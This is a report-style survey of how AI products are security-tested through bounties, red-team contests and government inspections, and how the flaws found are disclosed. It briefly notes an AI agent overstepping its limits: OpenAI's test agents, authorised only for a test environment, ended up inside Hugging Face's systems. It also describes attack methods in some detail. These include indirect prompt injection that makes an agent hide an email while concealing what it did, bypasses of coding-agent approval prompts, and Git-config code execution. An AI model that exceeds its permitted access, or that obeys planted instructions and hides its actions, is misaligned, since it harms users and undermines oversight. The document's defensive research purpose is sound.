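Microsoft tells people who find a vulnerability in an OpenAI model to report it to OpenAI. A tester who showed that the model behind Copilot was unusually easy to mislead might therefore get no payment from either company unless they also demonstrated harm in a product that one of them lists as eligible for a bounty. Under the rules of its Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty, Microsoft also does not usually pay for types of flaw for which it is already investigating broad mitigations.

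OpenAI's safety programme requires an attack on an agent to work at least half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). This rule makes reports easier to check, but it excludes an attack that works on one email in five. Someone who sent ten such emails would have an 89% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent.

Anthropic's policy has several rules specific to agents. If a user lets Claude Code edit files without asking, and another program then runs one of those files, Anthropic considers this the user's responsibility. It gives a lower "non-core" rank to flaws in GitHub Actions, the kind Guan and Meged found, unless they affect something more important. A report that leads only to a new warning in the documentation earns $100, the amount Guan received.

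Anthropic is also working on a broad repair for commands that get past Claude Code's approval prompt. Until it is finished, the company will probably close new reports of such bypasses as duplicates. This approach partly answers Meged's objection that bounties encourage companies to treat each bypass as an isolated bug. Meged told Help Net Security that Google had at least named the structural problem by calling its own fix an "Update to the Trust Model". However, Anthropic's approach gives testers less reason to look for new bypasses while the repair is unfinished.

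Many of the packages AI platforms depend on have no company behind them to pay bounties. In 2023 the security company Protect AI turned huntr into a bounty site for machine-learning software, which pays people who find flaws in open-source tools and model file formats. The bounties give testers a reason to examine code like the inference servers' described earlier. They don't give maintainers more time to fix the flaws, and SGLang's maintainers seem to have lacked time.

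### Contests against the models

A contest puts many testers on the same targets for a short time. In August 2023, more than 2,000 visitors to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, tried to make chatbots from eight companies misbehave. The 2024 event was more like a bug bounty. About 500 people tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and could win money by showing that its documentation needed correcting, so they could report flaws that involved no attacker.

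Gray Swan, founded by two Carnegie Mellon professors, has since run larger contests to test agents. The first, run with the UK government's AI Security Institute, lasted from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 44 simulated workplaces in which 22 models acted as agents. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients, and the tester had to obtain another patient's details. Testers could talk to the agent or plant instructions in material it would read. They didn't know whose model they were attacking. Software judged the results immediately, and experts from the institute could decide appeals.

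Every model failed repeatedly in every type of task. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect prompt injection in 27.1%. Those rates are higher than the contest's overall success rate per attempt, probably because one session could include many attempts. Gray Swan then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. Models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of tasks with one attack attempt per task, and most models did so in nearly all tasks with ten.

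Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a follow-up contest that Gray Swan ran with AI companies and the British and American institutes. It tested only indirect injection, and an attack normally counted only if the agent's final answer also hid what had happened. For instance, the user might ask for a summary of urgent emails, and the planted text would make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

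| | First contest | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | Nearly 2,000 | 464 |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |

The last line is not evidence that agents failed to improve between the contests, because the models, tasks and definition of success all changed. In the later contest, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their developers have since released newer versions of both models.

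The findings on transfer, meaning whether an attack on one model also works on another, may hold for longer. In both contests, attacks that beat a resistant model tended to beat weaker ones too. When Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 and reran them on the other models, the attacks succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the selected attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attack that beats the most resistant model therefore probably works on other developers' models too.

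These contests make some things too easy for the attacker. Testers in the successor saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew which action they had to trigger, while a stranger sending an email would have to guess. But the testers had to succeed in a single turn, and a real attacker could send a second email that built on the first.

The tools were also simulated, so these contests, like tests of a base model, couldn't find faults in a real product's harness. Gray Swan repeated the earlier format several times in 2026 and then opened a three-week bounty on indirect injection against production harnesses, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI company Reflection published in November.

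Gray Swan has a commercial interest in the results. It trains its own attack software on contestants' work and sells a filter that blocks attacks, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The blind design makes it harder for testers to favour a company. But Dziemian and colleagues shared the full set of attacks only with the two government institutes, while companies received the attacks on their own models and on open models. A business that builds an agent on one of the tested models can compare attack success rates but does not get most of the attacks behind them.

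### Pwn2Own and finished products

Pwn2Own contestants attack real software. The security company Trend Micro runs the contest through its Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys vulnerabilities and passes them to vendors. Contestants prepare in advance, then have 30 minutes to break into the product with a zero-day, a vulnerability that the product's maker doesn't know about. They receive less money if the vulnerability was already known. ZDI gives vendors the details and 90 days to release a patch before it publishes them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin*.

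The contest added AI products as targets in Berlin in May 2025. Trend Micro's *Pwn2Own Berlin Zero Days nicht nur für KI* lists six, all databases or software for running models, and counts twelve attempts. The first winner earned $20,000 for breaking into Chroma, a database that AI applications use to look up related text, as Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025) reports. Another team exploited a memory error in Redis, also a database. Daily Security Review's *Hackers Target VMware ESXi and Microsoft SharePoint Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025) describes how a third team combined four vulnerabilities to control NVIDIA's Triton inference server. On the last day, researchers from Wiz broke NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives isolated programs access to graphics processors. Childs (2025), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*, also records a successful attack on Triton with a bug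 that NVIDIA knew about but hadn't patched. Seven of the event's 28 zero-days were in the AI category, according to Paganini (2025), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*.

Coding agents joined in May 2026. These are the results for AI products, leaving out entries that teams withdrew:

| Product type | Attempts | New flaws | Partly new | Already known | Failed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents (Codex, Claude, Cursor) | 11 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 | $205,000 |
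| Software for running models or routing requests (LiteLLM, LM Studio, Ollama) | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | $153,750 |
| NVIDIA tools | 7 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | $117,500 |
| AI databases | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | $20,000 |

The whole event, which also covered browsers and operating systems, produced 47 zero-days and $1,298,250 in prizes (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*). Only three of the 26 attempts on AI products failed on stage. This failure rate is a poor estimate of how often a random attack would fail, because people enter when they already have a working attack.

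All four teams that attacked Anthropic's products succeeded, and all four used a bug that somebody already knew about. Childs records that Anthropic itself knew about one of the bugs used on the first day. When several teams find the same bug, there may be few easy ones left. It also means that a flaw can stay open while more people learn of it.

Most of these faults were in the harness or in the tools it uses. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) attributes the faults in the coding agents to two shared causes: developer tools with more abilities than an agent can safely have, and requests for users to accept risks they couldn't judge. Gray Swan's simulated tasks would have missed these faults. Pwn2Own contestants have little reason to measure how often a model follows planted instructions, because a single reliable exploit wins the prize.

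The contest also favours stable products. Ollama, which runs models on a user's own computer, changes so often that a contestant can spend weeks on an exploit and then find that the newest version has broken it. Places are limited because ZDI staff check each entry, set up the machine and watch the attack, so in 2026 they turned people away. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* (2026) reports that RyotaK, who found one of the Claude Code vulnerabilities described earlier, spent three weeks trying to register, and that some of those who couldn't enter released their findings instead.

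### Protection for people who test uninvited

Unlike a contestant, who has the organiser's permission, someone who notices a flaw in a live service and investigates it may be breaking the law. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and lets victims sue for some kinds of loss. In 2022, according to CyberScoop, the Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek charges under the act for good-faith security research. The policy covers only federal prosecutions, so a company can still sue, and it doesn't apply in other countries.

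An AI company can also easily close the tester's account. Someone studying a hosted model then has to stop, because they have no copy of the model to test on their own computer. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that companies were discouraging safety research through the implied threat of a ban.

In 2024, Longpre and a larger group proposed a safe harbour that would protect researchers from both lawsuits and account bans. A promise not to ban researchers is harder to keep than a promise not to sue them, because a jailbreak looks the same whether a researcher or a criminal types it, and automatic systems may block the account before anyone asks why. The group suggested that companies let trusted outside bodies vouch for researchers, or give banned researchers a proper appeal. After seeing a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its legal protection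 to cover academic research on model safety.

In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for others, published standard terms that any company can adopt for its AI systems. HackerOne (2026) says the terms give testers clear authorisation and legal protection. CyberScoop reports that they cover AI safety and unintended outputs as well as conventional security. They could therefore protect someone who tests whether a medical model recommends adult doses for children, while a promise that mentions only "vulnerabilities" might not.

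The terms protect testers only if a company adopts them. HackerOne's older standard terms, for security research, covered the disclosure programme that Anthropic (2026) closed in May. A bounty policy replaced that programme, and in HackerOne's record of it, the entries for both the older terms and the AI terms are blank. The policy contains Anthropic's own promise not to take legal action over research that, in its "sole determination", was a good-faith effort within the rules. The promise doesn't mention account closures. It covers searches for vulnerabilities, while jailbreaks and other safety problems go to a separate email address. Testers must keep a finding secret until Anthropic confirms in writing that they may publish.

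### The intrusion into OpenAI

In 2026 a team from Hacktron, a start-up that makes AI software for finding vulnerabilities, broke into OpenAI. According to press coverage listed on Hacktron's website, the team used Anthropic's Claude to reach employees' accounts and sensitive data on GitHub, and gained access to an internal code system. Hacktron has also reported serious flaws to other software makers, which supports its description of itself as a research team.

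Good intentions are only part of the usual test, however. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* excludes extortion, advises researchers to ask before doing anything borderline, and uses common practice among security researchers to judge disputes. Anthropic's conditions, for example, forbid testers to compromise any account but their own, download data, or exploit a flaw further than necessary to prove it. The same intrusion into Anthropic would probably have broken those conditions even if the team had reported everything immediately.

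A tester who gets into a first employee's account can stop there, report it, and ask for permission to continue. Going further can show how serious the problem is, because a company may dismiss a single leaked password as minor, and the danger becomes obvious only when someone follows it to the source code. But a tester who continues without permission relies on the company to forgive them afterwards. New terms for AI research would probably make little difference here, since an employee's account is an ordinary computer system even when its owner works on AI.

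Testers who use agents also have to control them. Anthropic's rules make the tester responsible for avoiding other people's data, but an agent can take many steps before anyone reads its log. In July, OpenAI's agents had permission to attack a test environment, but they ended up inside Hugging Face's systems.

### Work that no prize covers

Bounties and most contests reward attacks. They offer little to a nurse who notices that a model mishandles children's doses, although her report might prevent more harm than another way to bypass an approval prompt. The 2024 DEF CON event allowed such reports, but it tested one general-purpose model for a few days.

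Domain-specific models also get little outside testing. Gray Swan's scenarios included health care and finance, but the agents in them ran on general-purpose models and used fictional records. None of the Pwn2Own targets was a medical product. Testing a real medical product requires clinical knowledge, realistic data and often a hospital's cooperation, and the prizes described here would not pay for much of that.

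Bug bounties and contests also tend to miss risky combinations of different companies' tools, because a bounty usually covers only one company's products and a contest fixes the set of tools in advance.

### Comparing what an hour of testing finds

Comparing these contests by prize money per finding is misleading. Gray Swan's first contest paid about $2.80 per successful attack and its successor about $4.60, while Pwn2Own in 2026 paid about $27,600 per new vulnerability. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates from their count of successful attacks, which left many slight rewordings. One person submitted a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

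Counting reworded versions of the same attack as separate attacks can also mislead developers. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two automatic attack tools. One found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and the other found 4,282. Researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each set of attacks, and the copy trained on the larger set was easier to hijack. New attacks succeeded against it on up to 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think the more productive tool had mostly repeated a few tricks in different words.

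Prizes are also a poor measure of the hours behind a finding. One Gray Swan contestant told Forbes that he had earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges over almost a year. *Breaking AI Inference Systems* (Ventuzelo, 2025) describes an early audit of Ollama that ran from October 2024 to February 2025 and found seven vulnerabilities before Pwn2Own preparations began. Neither figure includes the people who searched and found nothing.

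A fair comparison of bounties and contests would use one version of one agent in its normal harness. Researchers would randomly assign testers of similar skill to bounty rules, a Gray Swan contest or a Pwn2Own contest, and record all their hours, including dead ends. The groups would need the same AI tools, because these can make a large difference. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, which was at first available only to selected organisations, scored 57.2 on one test of hacking ability, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Anthropic's best public model, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026).

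Judges who didn't know which group had sent each report would then sort the findings by the fault a developer would have to repair, so that reworded versions of the same finding counted only once. The yield for each set of rules would be the number of distinct faults of each severity divided by the hours worked.

The overlap between groups would also help estimate how many faults remain. If two groups each find 20 faults and 10 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 20 ÷ 10, or 40. If only two are the same, the estimate is 200. The method assumes that all faults are equally easy to find and that the groups search independently. Since everyone tends to find the easy faults first, the true number would probably be higher.

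## Tests organised by governments

Governments can choose which products to test, including the many that bounties and contests leave out because nobody has offered to pay for testing them. Some governments can also order companies to fix the flaws that testers find. China tests AI products through its regulators, a state research institute and the police. The United States and Britain have test centres that work with developers by agreement.

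### China's crowd test

In 2025 Chinese regulators organised a crowd test of 15 products from 10 companies. The products included base models, domain-specific models, agents and model development platforms, a wider range than in any bounty or contest described so far.

The testers found 281 vulnerabilities. The organisers classified 177 of them (63%) as specific to large models and 104 (37%) as conventional. They named five typical risks: improper output, information leaks, prompt injection, unlimited consumption of computing power, and conventional vulnerabilities.

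Unlimited consumption means that an attacker makes a model do far more work than a request should need, which costs the operator money and can slow the service for other users. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter, describes an example from outside the crowd test. Researchers at Peking University found that a short question about a tree diagram, or a string of random characters, could keep DeepSeek's R1 model reasoning without end.

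The share of vulnerabilities specific to large models looks very different from that in OpenClaw's record, where only 2.3% of advisories concerned the text that the model reads. Much of the gap probably comes from what each group counted. The Chinese organisers listed prompt injection as a typical risk, while OpenClaw's maintainers don't count it as a vulnerability on its own.

The conventional faults are easier to interpret. Companies large enough to be included in a national test still had over a hundred faults of kinds software engineers already knew, as Lai and Spring would have expected.

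The totals average about 19 vulnerabilities per product, but a few of the 15 products could account for most of them. The average also combines chatbots with development platforms, which have different faults. The totals don't show how severe the vulnerabilities were, how many the companies have fixed, how many hours the testers worked, or whether reworded versions of a prompt counted as separate vulnerabilities. A customer of one of the 10 companies could not use the totals to decide whether to keep using its product.

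The organisers announced the results in September 2025. A second test under the same rules would show whether the products were improving. Xinhua's *守护智能时代网络家园安全* (2026), a round-up of the national cybersecurity week in September 2026, mentions a new edition of China's AI safety framework and displays of security products for agents. It does not mention a second crowd test, but it may have omitted one.

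### Certificates from a state institute

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, tests AI products more regularly. It invited companies to register for its first assessments of 2026, with tests in June and July and product certificates afterwards. According to ChinAI, one assessment covers the trustworthiness of platforms for developing large models. Others cover coding models and AI smartphones.

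A certificate gives companies a reason to take part, but a company that expects to do badly can stay away. The products CAICT assesses are therefore probably safer than the average product on the market.

In July 2025 CAICT published security ratings for 15 models from three companies, in an assessment of coding models. Nine were Alibaba's Qwen models, four were Zhipu's GLM models and two came from DeepSeek.

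| CAICT's rating | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

CAICT leaves model names out of most of the results it reports, which makes the results hard to use. For example, it reported that when testers tried to manipulate a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, the rate at which it produced harmful content rose by 200%. Because CAICT didn't name the model, readers can't know to avoid it. It also didn't give the starting rate, so the rate could have risen from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

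According to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, a report on AI safety governance published in January 2026, Chinese organisations have not agreed on test methods, data or measures, so their results can't be compared. The report adds that few tests suit finance or medicine, that companies keep information about vulnerabilities to themselves, and that the industry has no common procedure for reporting, assessing and repairing them. The crowd test, held only months earlier, had evidently not produced such a procedure.

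In May 2026, three government bodies proposed a partial remedy in a policy on agents. *人工智能重塑网络安全治理格局* (禹 and 赖, 2026) reports that the policy calls for security rules covering an agent's development, deployment, use and maintenance. The government also wants to explore a system for sharing information and warnings about agents' supply chains. Such a system could warn companies about a weakness in the base model their agents are built on.

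### A compulsory standard for agents

In July 2026 China's standards authority approved a plan for a national standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications*, for agents that serve the public. 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly industry digest, calls it the world's first mandatory national standard for agent security. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, is responsible for the standard, and the telecoms company China Mobile leads the drafting.

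Approval of the plan only starts the drafting, so the standard's value will depend on requirements that the drafters have not yet settled. A compulsory minimum works well for faults with a known remedy. It could require a login on every tool server, or require a harness to show the full command before asking the user to approve it. Resistance to prompt injection is harder to standardise, because a model that passes a fixed set of attacks may fail against new ones.

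### What the police found

On 6 December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security published findings from a year of police inspections of models and services already on the government's registers. By the end of October, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the filing procedure for models and 955 applications had completed a separate registration, according to Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms* (2026).

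The bureau found that many companies had built products that send requests to another company's model, and wrongly assumed that the model's filing covered their products too. According to the technology news site IT之家 (2026), the bureau said that a company offering a service to the public is itself the provider and must register the service and assess its security. The bureau also warned that filing is an entry procedure and does not prove that even the base model is secure.

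This rule is right for faults in the harness but harder to apply to faults in the model. CAICT points out that companies building on someone else's model often know little about its data or parameters, and can only add filters and other protections around it. A company can honestly assess its own application and still miss a weakness inherited from the model. It needs the model's developer to tell it about known flaws, which a duty to register does not make the developer do.

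The police listed security faults from both of the crowd test's categories. They included weak passwords, missing access checks and accounts with excessive permissions, as well as prompt injection, careless handling of model output and supply chain weaknesses. Some products leaked access keys or personal information when an attacker bypassed the model's safety training. The bureau concluded that most operators focused on preventing the model from producing inappropriate content and had little verifiable control over where its output and data went. It told companies not to use the special nature of AI as an excuse for neglecting basic security.

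More than 60% of the companies inspected had problems with the sourcing, labelling or use of training data. One leading developer left the qualifications and training of its outside data labellers entirely to suppliers, and knew nothing about them. This is a compliance failure, and the police did not report any data poisoning. But a developer that doesn't know who labels its data would have trouble tracing a poisoned example to its source.

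The police also found over 200 AI services that had not completed the security grading and checks that China requires for computer systems. That is about 9% of the 2,200 entries on the two registers. The bureau did not say how many services it inspected, so the failure rate among those could be much higher. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*, another account of the findings, likewise gives no count of vulnerabilities and names no company.

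### Tests by agreement in the United States and Britain

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In January 2025 its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, published a study of agent hijacking, in which indirect prompt injection gets an agent to carry out an attacker's task. The staff tested an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks later used to test CaMeL.

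The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The staff and the British institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the tasks and testing them on others. The best one succeeded 81% of the time. A tester who had used only the published attacks would have thought the agent fairly safe. This is also a problem for certificates, since a company can prepare its product for a test it has already seen.

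Trying each attack 25 times instead of once raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The institute also added more damaging tasks, and the agent often complied. These tasks included running an attacker's program, copying out large amounts of a user's data and sending personalised phishing emails.

CAISI used similar tests to compare models from different countries. In September 2025 it reported that agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on leading US models. The tests were simulated, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation, because DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters. But because the developer doesn't have to be involved, CAISI could warn customers about a weakness without anyone starting to fix it.

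While working with OpenAI, CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent after the product launched in July 2025. At first its staff thought that OpenAI's other defences made the vulnerabilities useless to an attacker. They then combined the two with an attack that hijacked the agent, which worked about half the time. According to OpenAI, an attacker could have controlled the computer that the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

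This attack would be hard to place in either of the Chinese crowd test's two categories, because it depended on both conventional software faults and a model that followed planted text. Specialists in only one of these areas would probably have missed it. CAISI's staff could keep working on it after the first failure, whereas a bounty hunter might have moved on to an easier target.

Britain's AI Security Institute has concentrated on the safeguards that stop models from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI says the institute sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on the safeguards of products including ChatGPT Agent. Anthropic gave both governments' testers access to its safeguards. It says one jailbreak they found led it to restructure its defences against that whole class of attack, rather than block only that example.

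Governments also test how well a model can attack other systems, which is separate from whether someone can hijack the model. NIST described Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity tasks at the time, about four months behind leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. A company choosing a model for its email agent would learn little from that ranking about how well the model resists planted instructions.

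### Access, authority and secrecy

Government testers can examine evidence that bounty hunters can't see, such as the contracts and staff records showing that a developer didn't supervise its data labellers. Companies can also show a government centre an unreleased safeguard that they wouldn't show to hundreds of contestants. And governments can test products that attract few volunteers, as China did with domain-specific models.

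A government can also warn people who are not customers of any one vendor. CAICT cites a notice from China's national cybersecurity notification centre about using Ollama to run DeepSeek's models. Ollama's server required no login by default, so anyone who could reach a copy over the network could use it. Operators could respond to the notice by closing the server's port, without waiting for a new version.

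The power to demand repairs matters most when a vendor disputes the finding. Anthropic and GitHub could tell Guan that their agents were working as designed, and he could do little except publish. Chinese police can order a company to correct a security failing. They also told companies that a written security policy may count against them if they can't prove they followed it. The American and British centres can't order repairs, and developers can decline to take part in testing or to fix what the centres find. OpenAI made its repair quickly without an order, but companies reluctant to make repairs are also less likely to agree to testing.

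The crowd test's totals, CAICT's results for unnamed models and the police findings describe the industry as a whole, so they are of little use to a hospital choosing a product. Chinese companies publish few safety results for specific models themselves. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports on a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 releases from nine companies. Only 31 had a published safety result for the specific model, and only nine had one by the day of launch. The companies may have tested more models privately, and the review gave no comparable figure for American developers.

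There are good reasons to withhold a product's name while it has an unfixed vulnerability, but they are much weaker after the repair. OpenAI described CAISI's findings about ChatGPT Agent after fixing the vulnerabilities. American publication is also selective in that CAISI named DeepSeek in an unfavourable comparison with US models, while the public learned about OpenAI's vulnerabilities largely from OpenAI. A government that wants its own industry to succeed has a reason to publicise foreign weaknesses more readily than domestic ones.

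Governments also decide what counts as a flaw. In a joint test of R1, CAICT and the Chinese company Ant Group classed 6% of the model's reasoning as touching on sensitive categories, and called this a new kind of content risk. A foreign company might not consider all of those cases unsafe. Similarly, the crowd test's total for improper output doesn't distinguish answers that the authorities dislike from answers that reveal a password.

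The most serious objection to state testing is that it uncovers more unfixed vulnerabilities that intelligence services might want to use. Chinese law already requires researchers to report vulnerabilities to the authorities before making them public, which SecurityWeek describes as channelling elite research into "state intelligence pipelines". A single crowd test added another 281 vulnerabilities. CAISI also belongs to a government whose agencies break into foreign computers, though developers choose whether to work with CAISI.

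### What evidence would compare them

The organisers of the Chinese crowd test could answer several of these questions without naming any product. They could repeat each of the 281 attacks several times on the current versions and publish how many still work. If they broke down the results by severity and layer, readers could see whether companies had fixed the 104 conventional vulnerabilities faster than the 177 specific to large models. CAISI could do the same for everything it has reported to developers, including the reports that no company has described publicly.

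To compare the two approaches directly, two teams would need to test the same product. Engineers could build an agent from open-source parts and deliberately spread 50 faults across the model, the harness and the platform. One team would test it as a crowd, while the other, with the same budget, would work closely with the developers and have access to their internal records. The share of faults each team found would show how much the extra access helped. The test would have to include faults that cause harm only in combination, like those in ChatGPT Agent.

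The danger of letting governments know about vulnerabilities before they are fixed is harder to measure, because governments don't announce which ones they use. A coordinator could choose at random which reports to send to an authority immediately and which to send only after the fix, excluding vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. If attackers exploited the vulnerabilities reported early more often before a fix, that would be evidence of a leak or deliberate use. Such attacks are rare and often go unnoticed, so the trial would need many reports, and finding no difference would not prove that the authority had kept them safe.

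## Who must be told: reporting channels and legal duties

A government test centre usually knows which developer to contact about a flaw, but an outside researcher often has to work that out. Suppose a coding agent reads planted instructions on a web page and leaks a password. The company that trained the model could make it more resistant to such text. The harness maker could require approval before data leaves the computer, the author of the browsing tool could block unknown addresses, and the hosting platform could deny the agent access to the password. Each could reasonably tell the researcher that one of the others is responsible.

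### One Git setting, seven coding agents

On 1 September 2026 Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security published GitSpawn, a set of eight findings in seven coding agents. Git, the version-control program, keeps each project's settings in a hidden folder. One setting names a helper program, which Git runs when it checks which files have changed. Agents make that check constantly, so an attacker who controls the setting can run code on the programmer's computer. Cloning a project doesn't copy these settings, so the attacker has to deliver the whole folder some other way, such as in a shared zip file or on a USB stick.

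The most obvious place to fix this is Git. However, grith's *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents* reports that a researcher described the danger in 2022 and that Git's developers called the setting a feature they had no plans to change. Each agent maker therefore had to protect its own product. An agent can do this by switching the setting off each time it calls Git. Many commentators recommend a safety option that Git added in 2022, but it did not stop the attack when grith tried it.

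Rosales reported the flaw to the agent makers one by one. grith, which sells security software for coding agents, lists these results:

| Agent | Reported | Company's response | On 1 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first path | 26 June | Duplicate of a report from the same day | Fixed |
| Qwen Code | 7 July | Accepted | Not fixed |
| Goose | 13 July | Acknowledged | Fixed |
| Grok Build | 14 July | Duplicate of an earlier report | Not fixed |
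| Claude Code, second path | 15 July | Duplicate of an internal ticket | Not fixed |
| Hermes | 20 July | None | Not fixed |
| Codex | No date given | OpenAI published advisories | Fixed |

The title of Manifold's report also names Cursor, which grith's list omits. (Grok Build was then a separate product from Cursor, which took over the name in November.)

grith criticises companies for closing reports as duplicates and leaving the flaws open, but the label meant different things in different cases. Anthropic fixed the first Claude Code path within three days of a report it had called a duplicate. The other two duplicates were still open when Rosales published. A finder who gets this reply can't tell whether a repair is coming.

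Some of the gaps closed soon afterwards. By 9 September, grith had found that recent versions of Claude Code switched the setting off on every call to Git, though it couldn't tell whether Anthropic had made the change because of the report. Hermes's developers had ignored the private report but have since merged a fix, which HOL's *CVE-2026-71963* describes.

Telling the vendor doesn't mean customers hear about it. In July, Rosales had told Cursor about a different flaw, which let a project run commands before the user had said whether to trust it. Cursor shipped a fix in three days. It then closed the report as having no security impact and published no advisory, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*.

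### How long six companies took

Wiz's *GhostApproval* gives a better measure of delay because it includes a dated record of how Wiz disclosed a symbolic-link flaw it found in six coding assistants. Wiz sent its first report on 12 February 2026 and reported the flaw to the sixth company on 5 March. Amazon fixed the flaw 83 days after Wiz reported it, Google after 85 days and Cursor after 98. Augment acknowledged the report but had no fix when Wiz published on 8 July. Cognition, which makes Windsurf, took 113 days just to acknowledge the report.

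Anthropic rejected the report within a day. It later told Wiz that it had added a warning about symbolic links in version 2.1.32, nine days before the report arrived. But Wiz had tested version 2.1.42 and found that the approval prompt hid the real target. Perhaps the warning didn't cover the case Wiz tried. A shared record of versions and test results would have made it easier to check whether it did.

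Wiz told only the companies whose products it had tested. The maker of a seventh assistant with the same flaw would have learned about it only when it became public in July. As clinesec points out in *GhostApproval and the Coding-Agent Supply Chain*, some companies' positions changed again after publication, so customers also had to keep checking.

Reporting a flaw separately to each affected vendor can work well. PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker* lists a flaw from September 2026 that let browser extensions take over the agents in five AI browsing products. All five vendors fixed it and paid bounties.

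### Twelve reporting systems compared

For FLARE-AI, their proposal for a common reporting system, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, mostly in North America and Europe. Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously. Nine provided a way to make reports public, and eight had procedures for sharing them with other organisations. The forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. These are some of them:

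| System | What it accepts | Anonymous reports | Required fields | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security bounty | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems | No | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems | Yes | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google, AI bounty | Vulnerabilities in Google's systems | No | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any system | Yes | 13 | 23–29 |
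| CISA | Security incidents in any system | No | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents in any AI system | No | 15 | 53 |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | Yes | 7 | 19 |

The comparison dates from 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic has since replaced the programme behind its form.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among the eight companies with a procedure for sharing reports, but Longpre and colleagues found little sign that developers pass reports to competitors. They also found that only CERT/CC and Google ask on their forms whether the finder has already published the flaw or is about to. Companies and coordinators said they needed this information to decide what to handle first.

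### One form, several recipients

FLARE-AI's form starts by asking whether harm has already happened and whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw. The answers sort reports roughly like this:

| | An attacker could use it | No attacker is involved |
|---|---|---|
| Harm has happened | Security incident: a malicious package steals a company's credentials | Other incident: an agent deletes a folder its user needs |
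| No harm yet | Vulnerability: a Git setting can run an attacker's code | Hazard: a medical model would recommend adult doses for children |

Another opening question is whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the form stops and directs the finder to the proper authorities, because merely possessing the evidence may be a crime.

The finder then names the affected system and describes the problem. Only six fields are compulsory, and the form shows further relevant questions, up to about 30. For example, a report about a possible attack leads to questions about the access an attacker would need. The software turns the answers into a machine-readable file and suggests recipients based on the systems named. The finder chooses among dozens of developers, coordinators, agencies and databases, and the software sends the report by email or directly into their tracking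 systems, converting it to the recipient's format if necessary. The software doesn't keep a central copy, since one would be a tempting target for attackers. The finder can also download the file and send it personally.

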